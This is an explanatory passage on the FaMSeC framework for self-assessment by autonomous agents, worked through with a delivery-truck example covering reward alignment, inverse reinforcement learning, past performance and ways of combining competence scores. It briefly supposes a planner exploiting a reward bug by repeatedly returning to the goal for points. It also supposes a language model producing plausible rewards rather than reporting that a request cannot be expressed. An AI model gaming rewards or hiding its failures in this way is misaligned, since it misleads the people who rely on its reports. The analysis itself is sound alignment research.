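When there are no logs, Israelsen and colleagues suggest checking whether the model has the properties that safe and efficient planning requires. Formal methods, which check a system by mathematical proof or exhaustive calculation, could do this before departure. For example, software could calculate the highest probability of escaping the gang from each of the truck's 2,025 joint positions. If that probability is zero at a dead end where a real driver would reverse, the designers have probably left out an action.

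A check like this finds gaps in how the model represents the task, but it can't show whether the model's numbers are right. A model that gives each move a 0.7 probability of success could pass every check even if the real truck's moves succeed only half the time. These methods also need a precise logical statement of what to check, which is hard for most users to write, and they become very slow on large problems with a lot of randomness.

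Another suggestion is to measure how far a model departs from something more realistic. The truck's designers could, for example, run the same policy on the 45-junction model and on a finer one with 90 positions. If the predicted rewards agree, the coarse model is probably detailed enough, unless both contain the same mistake about the gang.

Measuring the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a simulation and reality, can expose such shared mistakes. Engineers could give the same commands to the simulated truck and the physical one, and record how far their positions and arrival times differ. Israelsen and colleagues point to studies that do this for the gaits of four-legged robots and for policies trained in simulation. The physical runs don't have to take place on the network where the truck will work. Engineers could test the truck's steering and braking on a closed track before its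 first delivery, but without a motorcycle gang there, they could not test the model's assumptions about pursuit.

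## How could an agent tell whether it has understood the command?

A model can predict every movement of the truck correctly and still represent a different task from the one the user requested. The interpretation factor, $I_A$, is meant to detect this error, but FaMSeC has no implementation of it.

An agent's understanding of a command is hard to assess partly because it comes at the very start of the agent's reasoning. An evaluator can compare a solver's rewards and policies with a standard, but the choice of states and rewards comes from the user's intentions and the designers' judgement. The execution log can at least help the agent assess model validity, but no log records what the dispatcher intended.

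The 2024 paper divides the factor into two parts, correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the agent's preferences match the user's, where the agent prefers one trip to another if that trip earns a higher total reward. Coverage is whether the model represents everything about the task that matters to the user. A truck could rank every trip by speed and safety exactly as the dispatcher does but have no way to represent her wish to save fuel.

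### Why the reward numbers can't be compared directly

Very different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so comparing the agent's rewards with the user's is not a reliable way to check whether it has understood the command.

In the earlier example, the truck chooses between the long road, which always earns 100 points, and the two-step short road, which has a 10% risk of capture after the first step. If the penalty for capture is $C$ points, the short road earns 710 − 0.1$C$ on average, so the truck takes the long road whenever $C$ is above 6,100. Raising the penalty from 7,000 to 70,000 therefore doesn't change the truck's choice, but raising it from 6,000 to 6,200 does.

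Engineers may also change rewards on purpose without wanting to change the task, such as by adding a bonus for progress so that a learning agent finds the goal sooner. Suppose the truck gains 100 for each junction closer to the goal and loses 100 for each junction further away. Every delivery from a depot six junctions out then earns exactly 600 more, however winding the route, so the deliveries stay in the same order. Trips that end in capture must earn the same extra 600, or their place in the order can change. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that bonuses of this kind (potential-based reward shaping) preserve the agent's rankings as long as all the trips share the same starting conditions.

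If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, including the one the dispatcher wants. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines alignment more strictly. A robot is exactly aligned with a person if every policy that is optimal under the robot's rewards is also optimal under the person's. All-zero rewards fail this definition because they also make policies optimal that the person would reject.

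### Comparing rankings of trips

Rankings avoid most of these difficulties, and matching the user's ranking is the competency standard that Israelsen and colleagues suggest. Suppose the dispatcher ranks five possible trips, and the truck's software ranks them by total reward:

| Trip | Dispatcher's rank | Total reward | Agent's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe delivery after 6 steps | 1 | 400 | 1 |
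| Safe delivery after 12 steps | 2 | −200 | 2 |
| Safe delivery after 25 steps | 3 | −1,500 | 5 |
| Capture after 1 step | 4 | −1,100 | 3 |
| Capture after 3 steps | 5 | −1,300 | 4 |

The dispatcher would rather have a very late delivery than none. If the gang is going to take the load, she would rather lose it early, while there is time to send another truck.

Five trips make ten pairs. The dispatcher and the agent agree on eight of them and disagree on two, because the agent ranks both captures above the very late delivery. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

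$$\tau = \frac{8-2}{10} = 0.6$$

A tau of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Five trips are too few for a reliable score, because an agent that ranked them at random would score at least 0.6 about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders).

Muslimani and colleagues developed this comparison into a published measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It uses a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

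$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person's preferences and the rewards put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the rewards, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's preferences. The person doesn't have to compare every pair.

The coefficient depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards, and the discount factor can matter just as much. In the truck's case, a discount factor of 0.95 does not change the agent's ranking in the table. With 0.9, which one of the truck experiments used, the very late delivery is worth about −856 and both captures are worth exactly −1,000. The two disagreements disappear, one new tie appears, and the coefficient rises from 0.6 to 0.95 with the same rewards.

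The user also has to rank risky options, because her ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't show how much risk she would accept. Muslimani and colleagues use the example of a car whose rewards are 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. That order is sensible, but a drive with a 10% chance of a crash averages 4, so these rewards favour it over staying parked, and few passengers would agree. The dispatcher should therefore compare the short road and the long road with the chance of capture included.

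### Does a ranking score help in practice?

Muslimani and colleagues first tested the coefficient on 11 people who work with reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. The participants chose between ready-made reward functions for a simple simulated task. With the coefficient, they chose a function that trained a good policy 41% more often, and they found the work less demanding.

In a harder follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. An expert had watched pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. All the participants saw 15 of these pairs, along with the total reward each clip earned under the weights they were trying. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards touched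 down on the landing pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' rewards.

The difference is striking because both groups could work out the agreement for each pair themselves, and the coefficient only summarized it. But the groups were tiny, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, and the expert was one of the researchers. The study supports giving engineers such a score while they write the rewards. It doesn't show that a deployed agent's score would predict whether a user will be satisfied.

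However, *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) reports that learned rewards with higher rank agreement did not necessarily train better policies. One explanation is that the test covers only the sampled trips, while a planner searches for the trip with the highest total reward. For example, a programming mistake might let the truck collect the 1,000 points every time it returns to the goal. If every sampled trip stops at the first arrival, the agent can match the dispatcher's ranking perfectly and still keep leaving the stadium and returning to collect more points.

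Agreement also varies widely between tasks. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used the coefficient to compare learned rewards with the true rewards of three simulated movement tasks. One learning method scored 0.88 on a running task and 0.35 on a standing task, so an agent can't assume that a good score on one task will hold for another.

In their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues also train reward models directly to maximise a smooth approximation of the coefficient. This is a sensible way to learn rewards, but if an agent learned this way, a high score on its training trips would be weak evidence that it had understood the command. To assess itself, it would need a second set of rankings that it had not learned from.

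### Learning what the user wants from what people do

A dispatcher may not have time to rank trips, but the company may have records of human drivers on the same roads. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain how those drivers behaved. Israelsen and colleagues say engineers could adapt this technique to score how correctly an agent has interpreted a command, with the user's true preferences as the competency standard.

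Because many rewards explain the same behaviour, the Bayesian version keeps a probability for each candidate instead of choosing one. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better action. At the truck's junction, the probability that a driver takes the long road under rewards $R$ is

$$P(\text{long}\mid R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_R(\text{long})}}{e^{\beta Q_R(\text{long})}+e^{\beta Q_R(\text{short})}}$$

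where $Q_R$ is the expected total reward of each road and $\beta$ expresses how reliably the driver picks the better one.

Suppose the software starts with equal probabilities for two capture penalties, 1,000 and 10,000, and $\beta$ is 0.005. The long road is worth 100 under either penalty. Under the smaller penalty the short road is worth 610, so a driver would take the long road only 7% of the time. Under the larger one the short road is worth −290, so a driver would take the long road 88% of the time. Observing one driver take the long road therefore raises the probability of the larger penalty from 50% to 92%, and observing a second do the same raises it to over 99%.

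*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses these probabilities for self-assessment. For each plausible set of rewards, the robot calculates its regret, which is how far its policy falls short of the best one, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than acting at random. The robot then finds a limit that its regret will probably not exceed, at a confidence level the user chooses, and asks for more demonstrations until that limit is low enough.

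In the truck's case, the software would plan to take the long road after the first demonstration. There is still an 8% chance that the smaller penalty is the right one, in which case the plan would have a regret of 2, meaning its shortfall would be twice that of choosing a road by coin toss. The software can't rule this out with 95% confidence, so it asks for another demonstration. After the second, the chance is below 1% and the software can stop asking.

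Trinh and colleagues tested the method on small simulated grids with four kinds of square. The upper bounds on regret were loose after one or two demonstrations and close to zero after five or six, and the actual regret almost always stayed within them. The robot needed fewer demonstrations when it could choose the situations it was shown.

This is the closest published method to a working correctness score, because the robot can use it to assess itself without knowing the user's true rewards. The score depends on $\beta$, though, and if the drivers were trainees who chose roads almost at random, the software would infer far too much from their choices.

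Brown and colleagues propose a short "driver's test" that a user could give to any robot. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a few well-chosen questions can determine whether a robot is exactly aligned. A question can simply ask which of two trips the robot prefers. At the truck's junction one question is enough, since a truck that prefers the long road must have a capture penalty above 6,100. Watching the robot's actions alone can't determine whether it is exactly aligned. The exact-alignment test gives only a pass or a fail, so it could serve as a minimum standard for the factor but would not show how close a failing truck came to passing.

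### Is everything that matters in the model?

All of these methods assume that their features are sufficient to describe what the person wants. Trinh and colleagues build rewards from a fixed list of features of each state, and Brown and colleagues prove their results for a robot and a person who share such a list. Participants in the lunar lander study received eight features, which the researchers assumed were sufficient.

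The truck's model has no variable for fuel, just as it had none for the dispatcher's parcel. A truck with a full tank and a truck about to run dry at the same junction are in the same state, so no reward can make the truck refuel when its tank is low. A penalty per step would discourage long trips, but it couldn't change how the truck drives as the tank empties. Adding a fuel gauge with 11 levels would solve the problem and increase the number of states from 2,025 to 22,275.

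Without the gauge, the methods for correctness can give wrong answers with high confidence. Suppose the two drivers took the long road because it is flat and saves fuel. If the software can explain their choice only by fear of the gang, it assigns over 99% probability to a large capture penalty. On another network it may then choose a long climb to avoid the gang, the opposite of what the drivers would have done.

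Rankings can sometimes reveal that the model lacks something the dispatcher cares about. If she consistently prefers one of two trips that the model scores the same, or if no choice of rewards reproduces her rankings, then either she is inconsistent or the model is missing something. But this works only if she can see the difference between the trips. If the software shows them as lines on a map, with no fuel readings, she has no reason to rank one above the other.

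Israelsen and colleagues set out two properties that a coverage measure should have:

- It should rise when designers add relevant states to the model, and fall when they remove or merge them.
- It should not change between models that are functionally equivalent. Whether the truck records its fuel in litres or as the distance it can still drive, the score should be the same.

Simple measures fail these tests. If the score were the number of variables, a model would score higher for recording the colour of the gang's motorcycles. If it were the number of states, a model with a 100-level gauge would score higher than one with an 11-level gauge, even if both led to the same decisions.

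A checklist of the dispatcher's concerns gives a better measure. If she cares about time, capture and fuel, a model that represents only the first two scores two thirds. Adding a fuel gauge raises the score to 1, and the motorcycles and the choice of units don't affect it. However, someone has to write the complete list first, but the score is meant to catch requirements that people forget. Splitting one concern into two would also change the score.

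Israelsen and colleagues say they are "unaware" of any technique that determines whether a model can express a user's goals, or whether it expresses all of them. They see this as part of a much larger unsolved problem in AI, which is how to know that a representation is necessary and sufficient for a task. One of their suggestions is to train a neural network to encode a model known to describe the task acceptably, then measure how far other models are from it. This reference model resembles the trusted solver in the solver quality factor and has a similar weakness, because the score can be no better than the reference. For example, if the reference model left out fuel, a truck with no fuel gauge would still get a full score.

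### Commands in ordinary language

Most dispatchers would rather type a sentence than rank trips. The natural-language interface that Israelsen and colleagues described in 2018 would use a fixed vocabulary for each type of mission. For the truck, typing "careful" might set the capture penalty to 10,000, and typing "urgent" might raise the penalty per step from 100 to 200.

A fixed vocabulary makes unknown phrases easy to detect. If the dispatcher types "save fuel" and the list has no such phrase, the software can report that it doesn't understand. But recognising every word doesn't show that the software has understood the command. With "careful" alone, the truck takes the long road. With "careful but urgent", the long road is worth −800 and the short road averages −480, so the truck takes the short road despite its 10% risk of capture. The software would still report full understanding because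 both words are in its list, even though "urgent" has cancelled the effect of "careful".

Language models can interpret a much wider range of commands than a fixed list allows, and the 2024 paper suggests using them to draw out a user's goals and check them. But they can hide a failure that the fixed list would reveal. If asked to turn "save fuel" into rewards for a model that doesn't include fuel, a language model may well produce something plausible, such as a larger penalty per step, instead of reporting that the request can't be expressed.

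Trinh and colleagues' stopping rule suggests how an agent could detect an ambiguous command. The software could translate "stay clear of the gang" into rewards 20 times, plan a route for each version and compare the routes. If the capture penalties range from 7,000 to 70,000, the long road is best in every version and the agent doesn't need to ask. If three of the 20 penalties are below 6,100, the long road is a mistake in those three versions, or 15%. An agent that tolerates 5% should ask the dispatcher. It can use the difference between the routes to ask whether she would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing the load to arrive seven steps sooner.

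Trinh and colleagues tested their rule on demonstrations rather than sentences, and their probabilities come from a stated assumption about how people choose. Twenty translations by one language model are not independent, so the share that agree is not necessarily the probability that they are right. The model might mistranslate the sentence the same way every time, and the agent would then never ask for clarification.

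Such a check would estimate the correctness of a single command's translation and give the software a reason to ask before departure. It would not measure coverage, because all 20 translations use the same states. To find the missing fuel gauge, the software would have to compare the command with the model's list of variables and tell the dispatcher which of her words it could not represent.

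## What does past performance add to the other factors?

The past performance factor, $I_H$, covers what happened when the agent, or a similar one, actually attempted the task. Israelsen and colleagues explain what this factor should take into account, but FaMSeC has no formula for turning a record of earlier runs into a score.

### Testing the model and the policy together

Model validity and solver quality assess the agent's model and policy separately, while a real delivery tests both at once. The other two scores also apply only to the task at hand, but Israelsen and colleagues want past performance to draw on related tasks and other agents' attempts at similar ones.

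A truck can do well on both of the narrower tests and still fail on the road. Suppose its moves end at the intended junction as often as the model predicts, its planner matches the trusted solver, and its simulated runs succeed 80% of the time. The gang then catches it on four of its first five real trips. If the true success rate were 80%, a record that bad would occur less than 1% of the time. The record gives the engineers a reason to look for a fault, though it doesn't identify one. For example, the goodness-of-fit test might have covered the truck's steering but not the gang's pursuit.

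The 2024 paper gives an example in which the problem comes from outside the truck. High fuel prices lead the gang to save fuel, either by giving up each chase after a fixed number of steps or by waiting to ambush vehicles at places that are hard to escape from. The truck's model includes neither behavior, and its designers may not have known about them. But the truck might learn of them while delivering other goods, or from the records of another truck or delivery company, and could then revise its self-assessment before, during or after a run.

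If the gang gives up early, the truck is safer than its model predicts, but ambushes make some roads much more dangerous. A shared record therefore has to include where and when each capture took place. It also needs the date of each delivery, because the gang behaved differently before the price rise.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest that past performance could adjust or even override the solver quality and model validity scores in some cases, because those scores depend more on the model's predictions. They also suggest training a statistical model to learn how the factors depend on one another. Training it would require scores for all the factors from many runs, and nobody can collect those until every factor has a formula.

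### A success rate from five runs

A simple version of the factor could estimate the truck's success rate from its record. The following calculation is an illustration and isn't part of FaMSeC.

Before the first run, the software treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, an assumption called a uniform prior. After $n$ runs with $s$ safe deliveries, the expected success rate is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. One safe delivery in five runs gives 2/7, or about 29%. This is higher than the observed 20% because, after only five runs, the prior still pulls the estimate toward 50%.

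Now suppose that two of the five runs took place on a different road network, and the evaluator decides that they should count for half. With a weight $w_i$ for each run, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a safe delivery and 0 for a capture, the estimate becomes

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{2+\sum_i w_i}$$

The five runs now count as four. The effect on the estimate depends on which two runs the evaluator discounted:

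| Weight of the two runs on the other network | Both ended in capture | One was the safe delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The choice of weight can therefore change the estimate from the same five trips by a factor of two. In FaMSeC's terms, the weights belong to the competency standard. An evaluator ought to set them before seeing the results, since it would otherwise be easy to discount the runs that went badly.

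The expected rate also needs a measure of how much evidence supports it. A truck with no history has an expected rate of 50%, and so does one that has delivered safely on 10 of 20 runs. Suppose the evaluator wants at least nine safe deliveries in ten. Under a uniform prior, the new truck has a 10% chance of meeting that standard, and the truck with one success in five has a chance of about 1 in 18,000. Reporting this probability would distinguish an untried truck from one with a bad record, since the 2024 table of expected behaviour gives both the same rating.

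A single run is weak evidence of competence, whether it succeeds or fails. In simulated deliveries that Israelsen and colleagues generated for their solver experiments, one "lucky" truck succeeded against the odds and earned a reward of about 793, while an "unlucky" one failed and received about −706.

### Systems that learn how much help they need

Researchers outside the Boulder group have built agents that learn their limits from experience. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) defines competence as the best level of autonomy for a situation, given the human help available. The paper's system chooses a level of autonomy with each action and learns from the person's responses which level suits which situation.

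The design combines three models. The first describes the task, as the truck's Markov decision process does. The second lists the levels of autonomy and which ones the system may use in each situation. The third predicts how the person will respond. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) formally defines each state as a situation paired with a level, and each action as a move paired with a level. The solver looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that never use a forbidden level.

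*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) uses four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person does the job. At the second, the system needs approval before it acts. At the third, it acts while a person watches and can take over, and at the highest it acts alone. The system may try a level it has not used before only if the person permits it, a safeguard called gated exploration.

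The truck can use the dispatcher's past responses to choose its level of autonomy, as this example with invented numbers shows. Asking the dispatcher before crossing a bridge takes 3 minutes of her time. Crossing while she watches takes 1 minute, plus another 10 if she has to take over. If she took over once in the first five crossings, a uniform prior gives a 2/7 chance of a takeover on the next one, so a watched crossing takes 3.9 minutes on average and the truck should go back to asking. After 20 crossings with only one takeover, the chance is 1/11 and the average is 1.9 minutes, so the truck should cross while she watches.

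The 2020 paper tested the approach in simulation on a campus delivery robot and an autonomous vehicle. The 2022 paper adds more simulations and a preliminary test on a prototype vehicle. Its main theoretical result is that the system's level of autonomy converges to the best one as it learns to predict the person's responses. But this result applies only after enough feedback, which a truck may need many cautious trips to gather.

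Convergence also depends on who the system learns from. The original model assumes one operator whose behaviour doesn't change. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends it to several operators and to operators whose behaviour shifts during deployment. The extended model keeps the same convergence guarantees and did better than the original in the paper's experiments.

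A related paper, *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, 2019), describes a system for situations that the main planner was not built for. The system switches between an ordinary decision process and a set of exception handlers, each designed for one kind of trouble. It keeps estimating the probability that conditions are normal, because it can't be sure from its sensors. The paper applies the method to autonomous driving. A truck built this way might have one handler for a blocked road and another for a failed ground sensor.

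Like past performance, the competence-aware design can account for facts that the agent's model omits. The system doesn't have to know why a person restricts it. For instance, a robot's sensors may not detect black ice on a pavement, but the robot can still learn that its supervisor won't let it cross there unwatched. Basich and colleagues see this as an advantage because the system can respect human knowledge that it couldn't work out for itself.

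Israelsen and colleagues point out that these systems aim to improve an agent's performance on one problem, while FaMSeC aims to report competence to a person across many possible tasks. The level of autonomy can't replace such a report, because it depends on how easily the agent can get help as well as on its ability. If a better phone line cut the time for asking the dispatcher to half a minute, the truck would ask before every bridge, even though its driving would be no worse.

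A supervisor's responses also don't measure whether runs succeed. When the dispatcher refuses a crossing, nobody finds out whether the truck would have made it. A FaMSeC truck would have the same gap in its record if she cancelled every run with a low score. The log would contain only the runs that looked promising, and their success rate would overestimate how often the cancelled runs would have succeeded.

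### Which past runs are similar enough?

FaMSeC doesn't define when two tasks are similar, and the half weight in the example above was an arbitrary choice. The fuel-price example shows how much depends on it. Suppose another truck has made 20 deliveries since prices rose:

| Route | Runs | Safe deliveries | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses a bridge | 8 | 2 | 30% |
| Avoids the bridges | 12 | 12 | 93% |
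| All runs together | 20 | 14 | 68% |

The combined figure of 68% is wrong both for routes with bridges and for routes without them. A truck about to cross a bridge should use the 30% figure, but it can do so only if someone has recognised that bridges affect performance.

Dividing the record too finely causes the opposite problem. If the engineers split the eight bridge runs by bridge and by time of day, they might get four groups of two. With two runs and a uniform prior, the estimate can only be 25%, 50% or 75%, which is of little use to a dispatcher.

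The features the agent already uses may not capture similarity. The surrogate model in the truck experiments used only the number of junctions and the probability that the truck moves as intended. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that other features, such as the distance to the goal, probably matter too.

A competence-aware system has to judge whether feedback from one situation applies to another. A robot's experience of pushing doors open is little help with doors it has to pull, so *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* treats the kind of door as relevant. It also limits how far an autonomous vehicle can generalise feedback from one traffic situation to another. The designers set these limits, so they have to know in advance which differences are important.

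Basich and colleagues later developed iterative state space refinement, which lets the system find some of these differences itself. The system looks for situations in which it can't predict the person's feedback, then divides them using a feature that its model had ignored. Suppose the dispatcher approves five of the truck's ten requests to cross a bridge. With a uniform prior, the truck expects approval half of the time and learns little. If it separates the requests by wind speed and finds five approvals in calm weather and five refusals in high wind, its estimates become 86% for calm weather and 14% for high wind. The method needs no extra input from the dispatcher, but it can't help if the truck has no record of the wind.

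This suggests that two tasks can be counted as similar for past performance if knowing the difference between them doesn't improve the prediction of success. Testing this takes more data than it does with approvals, because the dispatcher can respond at every bridge on a trip, but each trip has only one outcome. With many candidate features and few deliveries, some feature will probably seem to explain the captures by chance, so the engineers would have to check it on later runs.

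Past performance is a better guide when the agent, as well as the task, is similar to the current one. It measures the model and the policy together, so a change to either makes the old record less relevant. If engineers replace the truck's planner, its earlier captures may only reflect the old planner's mistakes. The record of another company's truck raises the same doubt, since that truck may have faced the same gang with very different software.

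### Counting the same logs twice

Past performance and model validity can be assessed from the same execution logs, which record both how each run ended and the moves made along the way. If the gang rides faster than the model predicts, the same five trips can lower both scores. This doesn't distort a diagnosis, because the truck is failing and its model is wrong, but it is a mistake to treat the two low scores as independent evidence.

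In the success-rate example, after one safe delivery in five runs, the chance that the truck's true success rate is above 50% is about 11%. If the software mistakenly counts each run twice, the record becomes two successes in ten and the chance falls to about 3%, so the truck would be much more certain of its incompetence without any new evidence.

Engineers can also count the same evidence twice by letting the agent revise its model after each run. The simulated runs behind the expected outcome score would then already reflect the four captures, and a low past performance score would count them again. Scoring expected outcome and solver quality during or after a task adds to the problem, because those scores would also use real logs.

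One remedy is to reserve some runs for each factor, but with only five runs, using two for model validity would leave three for past performance. Another is to divide the information in each run, so that past performance uses only the ending and model validity tests the moves given that ending. The truck could sort its simulated runs into deliveries and captures, then compare each real run with the matching group. If simulated captures happen mostly near the depot and all four real ones happened near the stadium, the model is probably wrong about the gang, whatever the success rate. But model validity would then ignore the number of captures, which may be the clearest sign that the model is wrong.

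## How can the five scores be combined into one report?

A dispatcher who receives five scores still has a single decision to make, which is whether to send the truck. Israelsen and colleagues therefore define a combined score, $I_F$, which is either the whole set of scores or the result of a function that merges them. In 2024 they described it as "largely notional" and offered three possibilities without developing any of them:

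- The agent lists all the relevant scores. The Boulder researchers have already done this with expected outcome and solver quality.
- The agent reports the lowest score, as a worst case.
- The agent applies a rule that respects how the factors depend on one another.

They expect the best choice to depend on the task and the summary's purpose. For example, a dispatcher approving runs may want one verdict, while an engineer looking for a fault needs the separate scores.

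Aitken and colleagues proposed a total score in 2016. Israelsen and colleagues (2018) describe that proposal as a notional mapping from the five factors to a scale such as −1 to +1. They give no formula, but they define the ends of the scale. A total of −1 means that some aspect of the task or its surroundings lies completely outside the agent's competence, and +1 means that every aspect lies well within it. A minimum fits these definitions better than an average, since one complete failure is enough for a total of −1. An average would reach −1 only if all five factors scored −1.

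### The unconverged policy

Merging the scores is difficult because one weak part of the agent can affect several of them. Israelsen and colleagues show this on the easiest of their three road networks, which has several escape routes. When the solver runs until its policy converges, the truck does well there and its expected outcome score is positive. They also simulated the truck with a policy that had not fully converged, and every run earned a total reward below zero, so the expected outcome score was −1.

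An unfinished policy can be this bad because some solvers account for distant rewards only gradually. Value iteration, for example, improves its estimates in rounds. If it starts from zero and stops after three rounds, the reward for reaching the goal affects only the estimates for positions within three moves of the goal, so a truck six moves away would plan as if the goal did not exist.

The truck scored −1 on both the easiest and the hardest network. The dispatcher should cancel the run on the hardest network, where the truck could not avoid capture, but on the easiest she only has to let the planner finish.

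The solver quality score can distinguish the cases. Suppose the trusted solver averages 500 on the easy network and the unfinished policy averages −1,000, each with a standard deviation of 400, and the reward range is 2,000. The solver quality score is then 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 2. On the hardest network the trusted solver fails too, so the truck's planner scores about 1. Israelsen and colleagues recommend reporting at least these two scores together.

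They also describe the relationship between solver quality and expected outcome as asymmetric. The expected outcome score can be trusted only if solver quality is good, but a low expected outcome is no reason to doubt the solver quality score, because a hard task is hard for both solvers that the agent compares.

Both halves of this claim need qualification. The researchers acknowledge that the −1 on the easy network accurately forecast what the unfinished policy would do in the model. The dispatcher would have been right to hold the truck back and wrong only to blame the road network. On a hopeless task, solver quality is correct but uninformative. If every road leads to the gang, a careless planner does almost as badly as a careful one, so both score close to 1.

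### Errors further up the chain

Some scores also depend on earlier stages of the agent's software. Israelsen and Ahmed call expected outcome and solver quality "downstream" factors, and the interpretation of the command and the model "upstream" ones. Israelsen and colleagues add that both downstream scores depend on model validity, so a low model validity score should cast doubt on a high score for either of them.

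A wrong model does more damage than a poor planner, because it makes the forecast wrong. Suppose again that a delivery earns 400 and a capture loses 1,300, and that the truck's model predicts safe delivery on 90% of runs. The expected outcome score is 0.47. If the real rate is 50%, the score should be −0.53. The solver quality score does not reveal the mistake, because the agent tests both solvers in the same wrong model.

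The downstream scores can also be too low, as when the gang gives up its chases early. A low model validity score therefore means that the accuracy of the downstream scores is unknown, so the agent should not simply lower them.

A misunderstood command affects everything after it. For example, a truck whose model can't represent the dispatcher's parcel may have accurate predictions, the best policy and an expected outcome of +1, but still arrive without the parcel.

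Past performance does not belong in this chain, because it comes from real runs and does not depend on the model or the policy being right. A bad record can contradict four good scores, so a combined report needs to show past performance alongside the other four.

### An average, a minimum and a gated report

Suppose that engineers have put all five factors on one scale from −1 to +1, where 0 is the lowest score the evaluator accepts for each factor. Nobody has built such a scale, but it would make it easiest to combine the scores with an average or a minimum. The invented scores below are for two trucks. One has an unfinished policy on an easy network, and the other has a finished policy on a network where capture is certain.

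| | Unfinished policy, easy network | Finished policy, hopeless network |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model validity | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Solver quality | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected outcome | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Past performance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | 0.0 | 0.36 |
| **Minimum** | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Gated report** | Planner too weak | Trip too dangerous |

#### Average

The average is misleading for both trucks. It rates the unfinished policy as just acceptable and the hopeless trip as fairly good, although both trucks fail on every simulated run. An average lets a high score make up for a low one, but understanding its orders perfectly does not make a truck less likely to meet the gang.

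Changing the weights does not solve the problem. The other four scores on the hopeless network average 0.7, so the expected-outcome score would need more than 41% of the total weight to bring the result below zero. If it had 42% and the other four split the rest equally, each would get 14.5%, and a truck with a worthless model (−1) and 0.8 on everything else would still score 0.54.

#### Minimum

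The minimum gives the dispatcher the right decision in both cases, and it is consistent with Israelsen and colleagues' remark that a shortfall in any one factor can dominate the assessment. But it doesn't distinguish the two trucks, even if the report names the lowest factor, because that factor is expected outcome for both. The dispatcher would therefore cancel a run that needed only more computing time.

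The minimum also becomes more pessimistic as factors are added. If estimation errors give each of five acceptable factors an independent 5% chance of scoring below its standard, at least one will do so on about 23% of runs.

#### Gated report

A gated report checks the factors in the order in which the agent's software does its work, and reports the first one that falls below its standard. Israelsen and colleagues do not specify a rule of this kind, but it is a simple way to respect the dependence they describe:

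1. If interpretation is weak, the dispatcher should rephrase the command.
2. If model validity is weak, engineers should test the model against real driving.
3. If solver quality is weak, the planner needs more time or different settings.
4. If expected outcome is weak, the dispatcher should cancel the run or change the task.

The truck on the easy network fails at step 3, and the one on the hopeless network fails at step 4, so the dispatcher learns whether to send the truck and what to do next.

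A gated report can still mislead because it stops at the first weak factor. A model validity score of −0.05 would be reported before an expected outcome of −1, so the dispatcher might wait for engineers to correct a small modelling error before learning that the trip was hopeless. Listing every weak factor, with the one furthest upstream first, would be safer. That first factor is not always the cause of the trouble, though, since the model may be wrong only about roads that the truck won't use. Stopping at any weak factor also raises false alarms as often as taking the minimum score does.

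The rule must also handle missing scores. Some factors may not apply to a task. Israelsen and colleagues note that solver quality is irrelevant when the agent can find an exact optimal policy, and that an agent that learns its transition probabilities as it works might combine solver quality with model validity. Interpretation, model validity and past performance may apply but have no formula yet. If the software filled those gaps with perfect scores, the average for the unfinished policy would rise from 0.0 to 0.22. A report based on today's methods should start at step 3 and state that nobody has checked the command or the model.

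### Why the two existing scales don't match

The example above assumed a common scale, but the two scores that researchers can calculate today use different ones. Expected outcome runs from −1 to +1 and solver quality from 0 to 2. Israelsen and colleagues chose different scales on purpose. They intended solver quality as a rough multiple of the trusted solver's competence, so a score of 1 means that a solver is as competent as the trusted one.

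Subtracting 1 from solver quality would make both scales run from −1 to +1, but the numbers would still mean different things:

| Score after subtracting 1 from solver quality | Expected outcome | Solver quality |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Certain to fall short of the standard | Much worse than the trusted solver |
| 0 | Breaks even on average | As good as the trusted solver |
| +1 | Certain to exceed the standard | Much better than the trusted solver |

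A score of 0 is a middling result for expected outcome but usually a good one for rescaled solver quality, where no planner can do better if the trusted solver is optimal. A truck that always exceeds the standard and has an optimal planner scores +1 for expected outcome and 0 for solver quality, so its average is 0.5 and its minimum is 0. A truck that only breaks even would have the same minimum.

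Taking the minimum of the rescaled scores can also identify the wrong factor as the weakest. A truck with an expected outcome of 0.4 and a solver quality of 0.9 would have rescaled scores of 0.4 and −0.1. Solver quality would then be the minimum, even though the planner is almost as good as the reference.

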